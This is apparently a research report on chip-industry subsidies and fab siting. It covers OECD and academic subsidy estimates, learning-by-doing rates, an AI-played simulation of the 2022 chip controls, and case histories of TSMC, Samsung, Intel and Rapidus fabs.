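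Belfield concedes that a strict agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and independent chip production. It would also offend importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they lost access, and could add to tension with China.

The argument about stockpiles is weaker for running models than for training them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. A haven with a modest supply of older chips might fall behind in training but still host a dangerous model that someone else trained.

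Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wants governments to keep chip production concentrated so that they could track new chips at a small number of factories and restrain AI development if it became too dangerous. At a minimum, Barnett thinks chipmaking machines should go only to countries that would probably accept future inspections. This aim is compatible, up to a point, with the case for a second source. Ten advanced fabs in four cooperative countries would be much safer from a blockade than ten in Taiwan, and not much harder to inspect. A subsidy race that put fabs in every country willing to pay would make inspection harder, even if it made supply more resilient.

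### A simulation with AI-played governments

The models above leave out most of the politics. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried to represent it in *GPS-BENCH* by having AI language models play the governments and companies affected by the American chip controls of October 2022. The 13 players included the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, TSMC, the European Union and a group of allied toolmakers. Each received a record of its real counterpart's past behaviour and could propose joint projects to the others.

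The players formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese players. Two rival building programmes emerged, one with an Arizona fab closed to China and a packaging line shared by the United States and Taiwan, and the other reliant on large Chinese state funds. When Le and colleagues told the players to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Their deals covered older chips and less powerful AI chips, but not the most advanced technology.

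This resembles the race between blocs that the bidding model predicts, but it is weak evidence for that model. The simulation used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data run to about 2024 and so probably covered the CHIPS Act, TSMC's Arizona project and China's chip funds. They may have reproduced what happened instead of working out what governments would do. The big change after a single instruction also shows that the result depends heavily on the wording of the task, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. And the players could promise billions without having to find the money.

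The same paper gives the CHIPS Act a net economic and fiscal score of −3 once it includes the subsidies that other countries introduced in response, and calls this the subsidy race "made quantitative". The score adds up pluses and minuses for the effects on different players, regardless of how large each effect is. A $1 billion loss and a $50 billion loss would count the same, so the score cannot show whether the race's costs exceeded its benefits.

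## Statistical studies of subsidies, location and learning

Whether a subsidy race wastes money depends on things that have to be measured, such as how often a subsidy changes where a company builds and how fast costs fall with experience. The most ambitious attempt to measure subsidies and learning in the chip industry is by Goldberg and colleagues, who combined historical research, a survey of recent policies and a model that infers subsidies from foundries' prices. The evidence on location comes mostly from American states competing for ordinary factories.

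### Sixty years of government support

Governments helped to create every large chip industry. The American armed forces bought 72% of all integrated circuits in 1965 and made their contractors share technology. Japan's trade ministry decided which companies could license foreign technology, and it forced changes that favoured the Japanese side in 40% of the cases submitted to it. The South Korean government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s, while three conglomerates, including Samsung, formed 22 alliances with foreign companies in three years. Taiwan's government built a pilot plant with the American company RCA and later spun TSMC off from its research programme.

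China had much less access to foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues find one explanation by the political scientist John Minnich compelling. He argues that until the 2010s, China's home market for chips was too small for the country to demand technology in return for market access. The market is now large enough for China to make that demand, but American controls forbid many of the deals it could seek.

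This history cannot show how much subsidies and foreign technology each contributed, because no country is a clean case of one without the other.

### How much governments pay

To cover recent years, Goldberg and colleagues used Global Trade Alert, a database of government measures that treat domestic and foreign companies differently. They picked out industrial policies with language-processing software, checked by hand which ones concerned chips, and looked up their budgets. They found 58 chip policies in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022, and most of the big packages dated from 2020 or later.

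China spent far more in dollars than anyone else, but South Korea spent the most relative to the size of its economy. South Korea's policies were worth $51 for every $1,000 of average annual GDP, compared with $42 in China. This is one basis for the conclusion that China's subsidies are not an outlier after adjusting for market size.

The comparison is weaker than it appears because a single Korean package from 2021, valued at $72 billion, makes up nearly all of Korea's total. Without it, the Korean figure would be about $4 per $1,000 of GDP. The equivalent figure for the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories is about $2. On this measure, China looks exceptional next to every large producer except Korea.

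The Chinese figure is also very uncertain. It implies a total of about $500 billion, of which $47 billion comes from the national chip investment fund (the Big Fund). The rest is a Chinese market research firm's estimate of provincial spending, and Goldberg and colleagues don't know how the firm made the estimate or whether it includes the Big Fund again. They also count public investments at full value, although the state receives shares in return. The data stop before the Big Fund's third phase in 2024, which brought the fund's capital to about $98 billion, according to Global Trade Alert.

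In June 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026) published a database, based on company accounts, of the grants, tax concessions and cheap loans that 525 large industrial firms in 15 sectors received from 2005 to 2024. The OECD found that chip companies worldwide received subsidies worth just over 2% of their revenue, but those based in China received nearly 10% in 2021 and 2022.

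The ranking reverses in absolute terms. North American chip companies received about $10 billion in 2024, Chinese ones $1.5 billion and European ones $1 billion, according to CNews' *Америка тратит на господдержку производителей чипов больше всех в мире* (2026). The OECD groups companies mainly by headquarters, so a tax break that an American company receives in Asia counts as support for a North American firm, and these amounts do not show what each government paid.

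The database also leaves out government investments in shares, which are important in China. The OECD's earlier study, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, included these investments and found over $50 billion of support for 21 chip companies between 2014 and 2018. Support for SMIC, China's largest foundry, exceeded 40% of its revenue, and Chinese firms received 86% of the equity that governments provided on better-than-market terms, as TechNode (2019) reported.

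| Measurement | What it counts | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2014–18 | Grants, tax relief, cheap loans and equity | Over 40% of revenue (SMIC) | Chinese firms received 86% of below-market equity |
| OECD, 2005–24 | The same without equity | Nearly 10% of revenue in 2021–22 | Just over 2% worldwide |
| Goldberg and colleagues, 2010–22 | Announced programmes at full value | $42 per $1,000 of GDP | $51 in South Korea |

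Goldberg and colleagues reasonably object to how the OECD valued equity. The OECD compared each company's annual profit with a required return, so a new fab that would make money only after several years could look subsidised. It also judged companies one at a time, whereas an investment fund may expect a few big successes to pay for many failures.

China has rejected the 2026 report as one-sided (Li, 2026, *Why China is defending industrial subsidies against ‘one-sided’ OECD report*). *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, a critique from the Chinese think tank CF40 carried by the newsletter Pekingnology, argues that the report's sample of 147 Chinese firms is too small. But Chinese companies have begun to publish less detail about their grants, and including the missing equity would raise the estimate. The 10% figure is therefore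 more likely to be too low than too high.

China's subsidies stand out relative to its companies' sales, but perhaps not relative to the size of its economy. The comparison with sales is the better measure of whether companies compete on equal terms. For a particular fab, the size of the subsidy offered matters more than either ratio.

The OECD also estimates that subsidies explain around 22% of the market share that growing firms gained between 2005 and 2023, and almost 60% for Chinese firms. Those estimates are a poor guide to advanced chips because they cover all 15 sectors, including steel and solar panels, where Chinese companies could buy the machines they needed.

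### Inferring subsidies from prices

Since so much Chinese support is hard to see, Goldberg and colleagues also tried to detect it indirectly. They used a confidential industry survey in which chip designers reported what they had paid foundries between 2004 and 2019. It has 17,089 responses and covers about a fifth of the wafers that fabless companies ordered. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how readily customers switch foundries when prices change. Among foundries offering the same technology, a 1% price rise costs a foundry about 16% of its orders.
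2. Use that sensitivity to work out the profit margin, and subtract it from the price to get the cost of a wafer. The calculation allows for foundries that charge less now in order to gain experience.
3. Explain the cost by wages, the complexity of the chip, the technology, the date and the foundry's experience.
4. Treat the average cost difference that remains between countries as the effect of subsidies.

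Suppose the model's other factors predict that a wafer from a Korean foundry should cost $1,000, with Taiwan as the benchmark, but it costs $934. The model attributes the $66 difference to the Korean government, which matches the 6.6% estimate for Korea. The estimates for the others are 6.8% for Japan, 6.3% for China, 6.2% for Singapore, 4.9% for Europe and 4.3% for the United States. China again falls within the range of its competitors.

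The residual also includes anything else that keeps a country's costs low year after year, such as cheap electricity or lax environmental rules. The model cannot measure Taiwan's own support because it uses Taiwan as the zero point. It excludes research subsidies, and it would probably miss much of the benefit of a construction grant, which lowers the cost of building a fab but not the cost of processing each additional wafer. Many of the subsidies governments now use to attract fabs are of this kind.

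The estimates have also changed between versions. In slides from October 2025, *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) put Europe second at 9.1% and the United States at 8.2%, while the newer version puts them last. China ranked in the middle both times, so that finding is more robust than the individual percentages.

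### The learning rate

The same model measures learning by doing. It counts a foundry's experience with a technology as the number of wafers the foundry has made with that technology, plus about 0.18 for each wafer it has made with other technologies and 0.14 for each wafer that foundries in other countries have made with the same technology. Cost is proportional to experience raised to the power of −0.364, so doubling experience cuts cost by about 22%, a percentage economists call the learning rate.

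In an invented example, a leading foundry has made 100,000 wafers at one process node and 200,000 at others, while foreign foundries have made 700,000 at the same node. The leading foundry's experience is 100,000 + 0.18 × 200,000 + 0.14 × 700,000 = 234,000, and each wafer costs it $1,000. A newcomer in another country has made only 20,000 wafers, all at this node, and can draw on the 800,000 that the others have made there.

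| Foundry | Experience (wafers) | Cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 234,000 | $1,000 |
| Leader after 100,000 more wafers at this node | 334,000 | about $880 |
| Newcomer that learns from foreign foundries | 132,000 | about $1,230 |
| Newcomer cut off from foreign learning | 20,000 | about $2,450 |

When the leader doubles its own output at the node, its costs fall by 12%, because the 22% reduction applies only when all its sources of experience double together. For the newcomer, other countries' experience matters much more than its own, and without that foreign experience its costs are twice as high. A real export control would not cut a foundry off so completely, since its engineers can still read patents, hire experienced people and take apart foreign chips.

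These spillovers between countries are the most important result for a subsidy race, and also the most fragile. If foundries learned only from their own output with the same technology, the estimated learning rate would be 4.5%. Adding what they learn from their other technologies raises it to 12.4%, and adding foreign experience raises it to 22.3% (95% confidence interval 16% to 28%).

The last step relies on evidence from countries that entered late. Chinese foundries, for example, started selling 90-nanometre wafers well below Taiwanese and Japanese prices, and their prices then fell slowly. Goldberg and colleagues infer that the newcomers had already learned from the leaders. Chinese government subsidies in the first years of production could also explain the pattern. The researchers cannot rule this out, but they found the same pattern in the other countries that entered late.

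This is somewhat reassuring, though those governments subsidised chips too. If early subsidies explain part of the pattern, the model overstates learning across borders and understates the subsidies, because it measures only support that stays constant over time.

Earlier versions also gave very different estimates. An abstract still on Lo Forte's *Working Papers* page describes learning as "smaller than commonly believed". The October 2025 slides give a rate of 44%, with a range of 21% to 60%. The February 2026 estimate is more precise and is consistent with the 20% to 30% that economists found for memory chips in the 1990s. It is reasonable to believe that learning is substantial and crosses borders, but a policy that works only if the rate is 22% would be risky. The data exclude memory chips, so they provide no direct evidence about high-bandwidth memory.

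### What the spillovers mean for a subsidy race

A subsidy for a fab in Arizona diverts orders from foundries elsewhere, but those foundries may also learn from the work it funds. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that much of this knowledge spreads through suppliers and customers. For instance, TSMC might solve a problem with ASML, which might then use the solution in its work with Samsung. In the 2010s Intel, Samsung and TSMC together owned about a quarter of ASML and helped pay for EUV research, and the results were to be available to every chipmaker "with no restrictions".

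No Chinese fab can now buy an EUV machine, so those spillovers do not reach China in the same way. They happen only while companies choose to share technology and governments allow it. Among allies, subsidies could therefore be less wasteful than the bidding model suggests, since a country that loses the fab may still get cheaper chips and better methods. Goldberg and colleagues raise the possibility of a "race to the top", in which several subsidised producers gain experience, compete harder and bring down prices for everyone. This is most likely if producers learn the most from their first few wafers.

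Some of the learning would happen without subsidies, however. The model implies that TSMC already accepts lower profit now so that it can produce more and learn to lower its future costs. In the model, its customers would pay about 9% more if the company ignored this learning when setting prices.

Whether a race would help or harm overall is still unknown. In February 2026 Goldberg and colleagues wrote that they were simulating a contest between two countries and hoped to have results soon. They do not appear to have published any, and the current abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research paper no longer mentions the simulation or the learning estimates. In an undated abstract for a talk, *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues reported that learning amplifies the effect of a national subsidy, while international competition for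 customers such as Nvidia reduces it. Their model thus allows for a "race to the top", but they have not shown that one happens.

### Do incentives change where companies build?

Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of American state and local incentives in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018). He concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive it. At least three quarters would have made a similar choice anyway, though governments tend to credit a subsidy with every plant that receives one. Many of the studies were biased towards finding an effect, so the true share of companies influenced may be nearer the bottom of the range.

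The share of companies whose decisions a subsidy changes has a large effect on value for money. If a state gives 100 companies $10 million each, it spends $1 billion. If that changes 25% of their decisions, each changed decision costs $40 million. If it changes 2%, each costs $500 million.

Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, studied large subsidy deals negotiated with individual companies, which averaged $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs. They compared the county that won each plant with the runner-up, reasoning that both were attractive enough to reach the final round. Employment in the plant's industry rose by roughly 1,500 in the winning county, but they found no strong evidence of wider growth.

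That design measures what a place gains by getting a plant, not whether the subsidy brought the plant there. Slattery addresses the second question with an auction model that estimates what each state was willing to pay. Her conclusion that companies captured the gains from bidding is consistent with Bartik's low percentages.

These results should make governments suspicious of companies that say a grant will decide where they build, but they apply poorly to choices between countries. Ohio and Texas share a currency, immigration law and export controls, and their construction costs are fairly close. Arizona and Taiwan differ on all of these, so a small incentive would probably change even fewer decisions between them.

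National chip subsidies, however, are much bigger than the typical incentives that Bartik's range describes. A credit worth 35% of investment could outweigh a cost difference that no ordinary state tax break would cover. Tariffs and pressure from Washington also make the effect of subsidies harder to isolate, because a company may build in Arizona for several reasons at once. In addition, whether the winner was a trustworthy host was not relevant to the American studies.

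Direct evidence on the CHIPS Act concerns jobs more than investment. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) studied its effect on employment, and in the working-paper version they attributed about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the core chip industry to the act, plus 28,000 to 35,000 in related industries. Ekelund (2026) reported in *New SIPA Research Finds that the CHIPS Act Created Jobs* that this was more than experts had predicted.

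Even at the highest total of 51,000 jobs, the act's $39 billion for factories works out to more than $760,000 a job if jobs were all it bought, before counting the tax credit. The final cost per job could be lower, because some of the money had not yet been paid out and many fabs had not opened. But employment is a side effect of a law meant to secure the supply of chips, and a highly automated fab could do that with few workers. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the investment companies would have made without the act.

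### The security value of a site

A wafer made in Arizona may sell for the same price as an identical one made in Taiwan, but only the Arizona wafer would still be available during a blockade of Taiwan. Studies based on prices, jobs or company accounts therefore miss the main reason for paying more to build in Arizona. The October 2025 slides explicitly set national security aside. Bown and Wang (2024) likewise treat the concentration of production in East Asia and the rise of China's industry as problems that go beyond the usual questions of industrial policy.

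Economists could estimate the dollar value of security only by assuming how likely a disaster is. For example, a fab might receive a $7 billion subsidy and run for 20 years. If the chance of a blockade is 1% a year, there is an 18% chance of at least one in that time, and the subsidy would break even if the fab then prevented about $38 billion of damage. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the fab would have to prevent about $350 billion. No blockade has ever cut off the supply of advanced chips, so economists have no past cases from which to estimate either the probability or the damage.

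## Case histories of chip factories and their accounts

The histories of individual fabs show what governments offered, which customers were waiting and what the companies built. They are weaker evidence of why a company chose a site, because nobody can observe what it would have done without the subsidy. The best-known fabs are the very large ones and the conspicuous failures, so they may not be typical. Much of the testimony also comes from executives and politicians who benefit from a particular explanation.

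### Arizona: from $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC announced its first advanced American fab in May 2020, a $12 billion project in Phoenix. It planned to make 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nanometres from 2024. The CHIPS Act was still two years away, but TSMC already had assurances of support from the federal government and Arizona. Phoenix agreed to spend about $205 million on roads and water pipes for the site.

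| Date | Total commitment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12bn | Assurances of support, but no subsidy law |
| December 2022 | $40bn | CHIPS Act in force since August |
| April 2024 | $65bn | Provisional offer of grants and loans |
| March 2025 | $165bn | Threat of tariffs on chips |
| July 2026 | $265bn | US-Taiwan memorandum in force; AI orders far above capacity |

The final federal award to TSMC, in November 2024, was for up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The award supported three fabs costing $65 billion, so the grants covered up to about 10% of their cost.

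On 4 December 2026 President Trump broke ground on a further phase of the site and put TSMC's investment at $365 billion, but TSMC told the news agency AFP that the figure is $265 billion, according to The Standard (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, added to the confusion by saying at the site that he had come to announce "another 100 billion", and some outlets, including the Hindustan Times, reported the higher total. The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* reported that, according to a company spokesperson, the latest $100 billion was the sum announced in July.

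The $265 billion plan has no firm timetable. It covers a research centre and 12 factories, which most accounts divide into ten fabs and two packaging plants. TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B* (2026) reports that an American official told Bloomberg one of the four latest additions might be for packaging, depending on the market, which would make nine fabs and three packaging plants.

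### What drew TSMC to Arizona

Wei told investors in January 2026 that TSMC chooses overseas sites according to its customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support" (TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). On this account, TSMC builds overseas because its customers need it to, and a subsidy only makes a site acceptable. The customers want some production outside Taiwan, and most of the largest are American.

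The Trump administration credits tariffs for TSMC's US investment. When TSMC raised its commitment in March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company was coming because it could avoid tariffs, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Trump*. The Straits Times instead traces the project to President Biden's CHIPS Act. Neither the tariffs nor the Act can explain the original decision, which came before the Act passed and before the tariff threats, although TSMC may have expected a subsidy at the time.

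The later increases are harder to explain because subsidies, tariffs and demand all rose at the same time. TSMC received no new grant for the $200 billion it added after the 2024 award. But the federal tax credit rose to 35% in the same period, so on a single $20 billion fab it could be worth more than the whole $6.6 billion grant. The groundbreaking on 4 December came four weeks before the deadline for starting construction, and the deadline may have influenced the timing.

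TSMC would probably still have built in Arizona if another government had offered it more money. It has also built in Japan and Germany, for different customers, and it expanded fastest at home. In October it had 13 fabs and packaging plants in progress in Taiwan and five or six overseas, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The Arizona fabs have so far added to Taiwanese production instead of replacing it. A larger American grant in 2020 might have brought a bigger first fab, but a shortage of skilled workers would still have delayed it. In 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production to 2025 because of that shortage and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Volume production began in late 2024, a little ahead of the revised date.

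### Process nodes and yield

The first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips. TSMC has finished the building for the second and is installing machines there. It plans to start making 3-nanometre chips in the second fab in the third quarter of 2027.

| Process node | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production overseas |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | Arizona, late 2024 |
| 3 nm | Late 2022 | Arizona, third quarter of 2027 (planned); Kumamoto, 2028 (planned) |
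| 2 nm | Late 2025 | Arizona, by 2030 (planned); Texas, 2031 (proposed) |
| 1.4 nm | 2028 (planned) | No announced date |

Arizona will therefore start making 3-nanometre chips almost five years after Taiwan. The delay is partly deliberate. In April 2026 Wei said that TSMC starts its newest node in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research and development (TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). A subsidy that pays for a building in Phoenix can't easily move the researchers in Hsinchu who solve the first problems with a new process.

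A delay of one node matters less for AI chips than for the newest phones. Nvidia designed its Blackwell processors for a 4-nanometre process, and the Arizona fab began making wafers for them in October 2025.

Wei said in January that the yield in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's. TSMC published no figures, and the comparison is for a process that its Taiwanese engineers had already refined for years. The second fab will show whether Arizona can do as well with a more difficult process. Still, the result counts against early fears that American fabs would waste many more wafers, and it supports the theory that a company can transfer what it has learned to a new site.

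### The price of producing in America

Lisa Su, the head of the American chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost the company between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. In 2022 Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had put the difference in production costs at 50%. The price AMD pays can rise by less than production costs because TSMC can absorb some of the extra cost and subsidies cover another part.

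Even a 20% premium for American manufacturing would add little to the price of an AI processor. By Epoch AI's estimates, the logic die in Nvidia's B200 costs under $960, so a 20% increase would add less than $192 to a product that sells for around $32,000. Makers of cheaper chips have more reason to object to the premium, so high profits on AI chips help make an American fab viable.

TSMC bears some of the extra cost of its overseas fabs itself. They will reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years, according to *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025 and expects about 44% growth, which implies about $176 billion in 2026. At that revenue, two points of margin is about $3.5 billion and four points is about $7 billion.

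These points are averages for the whole company, so they understate how much less profitable the overseas fabs are. For example, if overseas fabs brought in a tenth of revenue, a 2-point reduction in the overall margin would mean that their margin was 20 points below Taiwan's. TSMC can afford this for now, with a gross margin of 66.4% and net income of about $23.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The same plan would be much harder for a company with ordinary margins.

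The Arizona subsidiary nevertheless earned NT$54.0 billion (about $1.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than ten times as much as a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電美國廠獲利爆發 前三季大賺539億、年增逾10倍*. This is consistent with its lower margin, because a fab can be profitable while earning less on each sale than the fabs in Taiwan.

The reported profit may also overstate how well the project is doing. TSMC decides how to divide revenue and costs between the parent company and the subsidiary, and it does most of its research in Taiwan. Only one fab is running, so the accounts do not yet include depreciation (the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines) for the later fabs. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026) reports that Arizona's profit had already fallen by 8.2% between the first and second quarters, and that analysts expected more pressure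 as further fabs opened.

Government subsidies also improve these accounts. TSMC's subsidiaries in the United States, Japan, Germany and China received NT$167.6 billion (about $5.1 billion) in subsidies in the first nine months of 2026, almost all of it in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *TSMC receives record $5.1bn in subsidies* (2026). The total for the same months of 2025 was about $2.3 billion, according to The Tribune's *TSMC gets USD 4.71 billion aid from US, Japan, Germany, China* (2025). Neither article divides the money by country, so we cannot calculate from them what Arizona would have earned without subsidies.

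### Finishing an AI chip in the United States

TSMC cannot yet finish an Nvidia processor in Arizona. Its fab there makes the logic dies, but TSMC joins them to high-bandwidth memory on packaging lines in Taiwan. In January 2026 it was still applying for permits to build its first American packaging plant. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building its own plant near Phoenix, which it planned to open in 2028.

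Packaging is already the scarcer step. Wei said in July that the shortage was so severe that it limited customers' growth, and that TSMC would welcome competing suppliers (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). One competitor, Intel, has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. Some AI chip designers are considering its EMIB method, which connects dies through small silicon bridges. If a designer adapted an AI processor to EMIB, the processor could go through its last major step in the United States before TSMC's plant opens.

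The memory would still come from Asia. SK Hynix, the market leader, plans to stack and package high-bandwidth memory at a plant in Indiana from 2028, but the dies would come from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho, and the first was not due to produce wafers until 2027. An AI chip made entirely in the United States, including its memory, is therefore unlikely before 2028. Until then, the Arizona fab protects the supply of logic dies from a blockade of Taiwan much better than it protects the supply of finished AI chips.

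### Two bids for Texas

TSMC is now seeking a tax reduction by pointing to another possible American site. In a filing published on 23 November 2026, it asked Texas to limit school property taxes on a proposed $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, north-west of Houston. It called the limit a deciding factor and named Arizona as the alternative site, according to CNA's *TSMC unit seeks Texas property tax limit*.

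Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* reports that the reduction would be worth $354.1 million between 2028 and 2041, or 1.6% of the investment. Because most of the money would arrive years after TSMC began to build, its value in 2027 would be about $230 million at a discount rate of 7%, or 1% of the investment.

The tax relief would come to about $169,000 for each of the 2,099 jobs TSMC expects to create. But the agreement would require only 35 jobs, the legal minimum in a county of that size. TSMC would have to post a bond equal to 10% of the tax benefit.

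A saving of 1% would be unlikely to make TSMC choose Texas if Arizona were clearly better, and TSMC's filing lists Arizona's advantages, including nearby suppliers and trained workers. But if the two sites cost almost the same, even a small offer could change the company's choice. Mencinger (2026) explains in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* that companies must show they are considering other sites to qualify for the tax limit. The filing therefore can't establish whether the saving mattered, because an applicant that had already chosen Texas would have good reason to describe the tax limit in the same way.

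The state comptroller's office accepted that TSMC would not invest in Texas without the tax limit and recommended approval, but had not audited the company's projections. The governor and the school board in College Station still have to agree. Brazos County may then offer its own incentives, according to KXXV's *TSMC eyes Brazos County for $22.6 billion semiconductor facility*, so the total could rise.

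If all the spending qualified for the 35% federal credit, TSMC would receive $7.9 billion, about 22 times the school-tax reduction. The credit is available in either state, but construction must start by the end of 2026, and TSMC plans to start in Texas in 2027. To qualify there, it would need to do enough work or spend enough before the deadline to count as having started. Missing the deadline in Texas while qualifying in Arizona would cost TSMC far more than the school taxes.

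A large customer may also be drawing TSMC to the area. Elon Musk's companies plan a chip complex called Terafab in the next county, and TSMC has discussed using part of it. But Wei insists that TSMC run any fab it takes part in, while Musk has said that Terafab will run its own fabs and at most sublease space to TSMC, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. The Brazos County site would let TSMC run its own fab near Musk's companies.

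It makes little difference to American security whether the fab goes to Texas or Arizona. Building in Texas would offer some protection against a power failure or water shortage in Phoenix, but local Texas schools would receive about $405 million over 20 years instead of $759 million. If TSMC would have built in Texas anyway, the state's taxpayers would get nothing in return for the lost revenue.

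Samsung made much the same argument five years earlier, when it was choosing a site for a $17 billion fab. It first asked for a full 20-year property tax exemption, according to Community Impact's *Texas comptroller records show Taylor ISD Chapter 313 agreement* (2021). In a later document, it called the school-tax limit "a determining factor" and said it would otherwise probably build in Arizona, New York or South Korea (Community Impact, *Letter from comptroller shows state support for Samsung semiconductor facility location*, 2021).

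Samsung chose Taylor, a small town near Austin, and received about $981 million in state and local incentives, nearly 6% of the planned cost. Widner (2021), in *New Texas Samsung Factory Gets $981M Incentive Package*, notes that Samsung passed over land it already owned beside its Austin fab. At least part of the contest was therefore between sites about 30 miles apart. If Samsung had already decided to stay near its existing workers, the incentives may only have moved the plant from one county to the next.

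The subsidy secured the site but did not bring in customers. Samsung postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2026 because it lacked orders. It also reduced its plans, and the federal government cut its grant from a provisional $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion. The project's prospects improved in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Taylor. Two months later Texas added a $250 million grant, recorded in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Announced TSIF Public Listing*. A higher offer in 2021 might have drawn the fab to another American site, but it would not have brought in enough orders to fill the fab.

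### Japan and Germany

Governments offered four other projects more direct aid in proportion to their cost, with very different results.

| Project | Public support | Approximate share of cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Kumamoto | Up to ¥1.2tn for two fabs | 40% | First fab open; second due in 2028 |
| TSMC, Dresden | €5bn | Half | Production planned for 2027 |
| Intel, Magdeburg | €9.9bn offered | One third | Cancelled in 2025 |
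| Rapidus, Hokkaido | ¥1.7tn committed by 2025 | Most of its funding | Prototype in 2025; volume production planned for 2027 |

TSMC's **Kumamoto** site had customers from the start. Sony needed chips for its camera sensors, and it invested in the subsidiary that runs the site, as did the car-parts maker Denso. Toyota invested later. The first fab started volume production in late 2024, less than three years after construction began. It makes older types of chip, but in 2026 TSMC switched the second fab to 3 nanometres to meet demand for AI chips. The switch gave Japan a better deal, because the government had offered its support for a less advanced plant.

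The subsidy probably mattered more in Kumamoto than in Arizona. Kumamoto makes older chips, which earn less, so TSMC had less room to absorb the cost of building abroad. But another government could not easily have won the plant with a higher bid, because Sony's sensor factory is near the Kumamoto site.

Kumamoto is also a second source with its own risks. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the area in July 2026. The fab soon returned to normal production, and its third-quarter profit was almost the same as its second-quarter profit. An earthquake in Japan is unlikely to coincide with a blockade of Taiwan, so the site still makes a total loss of supply less likely.

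TSMC owns 70% of the **Dresden** venture, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which make chips for cars and industry, own 10% each. The plant reported a loss of NT$1.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which is normal for a fab that hasn't started production. The region already had fabs, suppliers and engineers. Germany's €5 billion subsidy may have been necessary to get the plant built in Europe, but the plant will not make processors for AI data centres.

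**Magdeburg** is the best test of the subsidy-race argument because Germany raised its offer and still lost the plant. In 2022 Intel announced a €17 billion project with about €6.8 billion in aid. A year later it enlarged the plan to €30 billion, and the government raised the promised aid to €9.9 billion. Intel postponed construction in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand.

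No other government outbid Germany for the Intel plant. When Intel cancelled it, the company also cancelled a plant in Poland and slowed construction in Ohio, where it also had large subsidies. Intel was losing money and had few outside customers for its foundry. An even larger German offer might have kept the project alive for a while, but Germany could then have paid for a fab with little to make. The government kept its money because the aid depended on construction.

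**Rapidus** is an attempt to create an advanced foundry in Japan, which had none. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in 2022 but put in only ¥7.3 billion between them, so the state has carried most of the risk. IBM supplied the 2-nanometre technology. Rapidus showed working prototype transistors in July 2025 and planned to start volume production in 2027.

A prototype is much easier to make than millions of good chips at a competitive price. Wei told investors in January that customers need two or three years to design a product for an advanced process, and another year or two to increase production. Wei's company competes with Rapidus, but Intel and Samsung have had the same difficulty despite having far more experience than Rapidus. No foreign government could have attracted Rapidus with a larger subsidy, since it exists to produce in Japan. Taxpayers may finance a fab that works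 technically but has too few customers.

### Fabs outside the allied group

None of these projects is an advanced fab that left the allied group for a higher subsidy. Such a move could still have happened elsewhere, since seven or eight famous projects are far from a full record of the industry and companies rarely publish the offers they refuse.

TSMC's fab in Nanjing is the closest example. TSMC has received Chinese subsidies for the plant, which earned NT$15.0 billion in the first half of 2026, second only to Arizona among the company's overseas sites. But TSMC opened it in 2018 with a 16-nanometre process, when it was already making 7-nanometre chips in Taiwan, and added an older 28-nanometre process in 2022. The plant was an expansion into a large market, and TSMC did not close any operations in allied countries to build it.

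TSMC's Nanjing fab shows that a government outside the group can attract production one or more generations behind the frontier. Such a government could not now obtain a 2-nanometre fab from TSMC in the same way, because the machines would need export licences, TSMC would risk its American grants and tax credits, and Taiwan's government would have to approve.

### Taiwan's technology limits and the "silicon shield"

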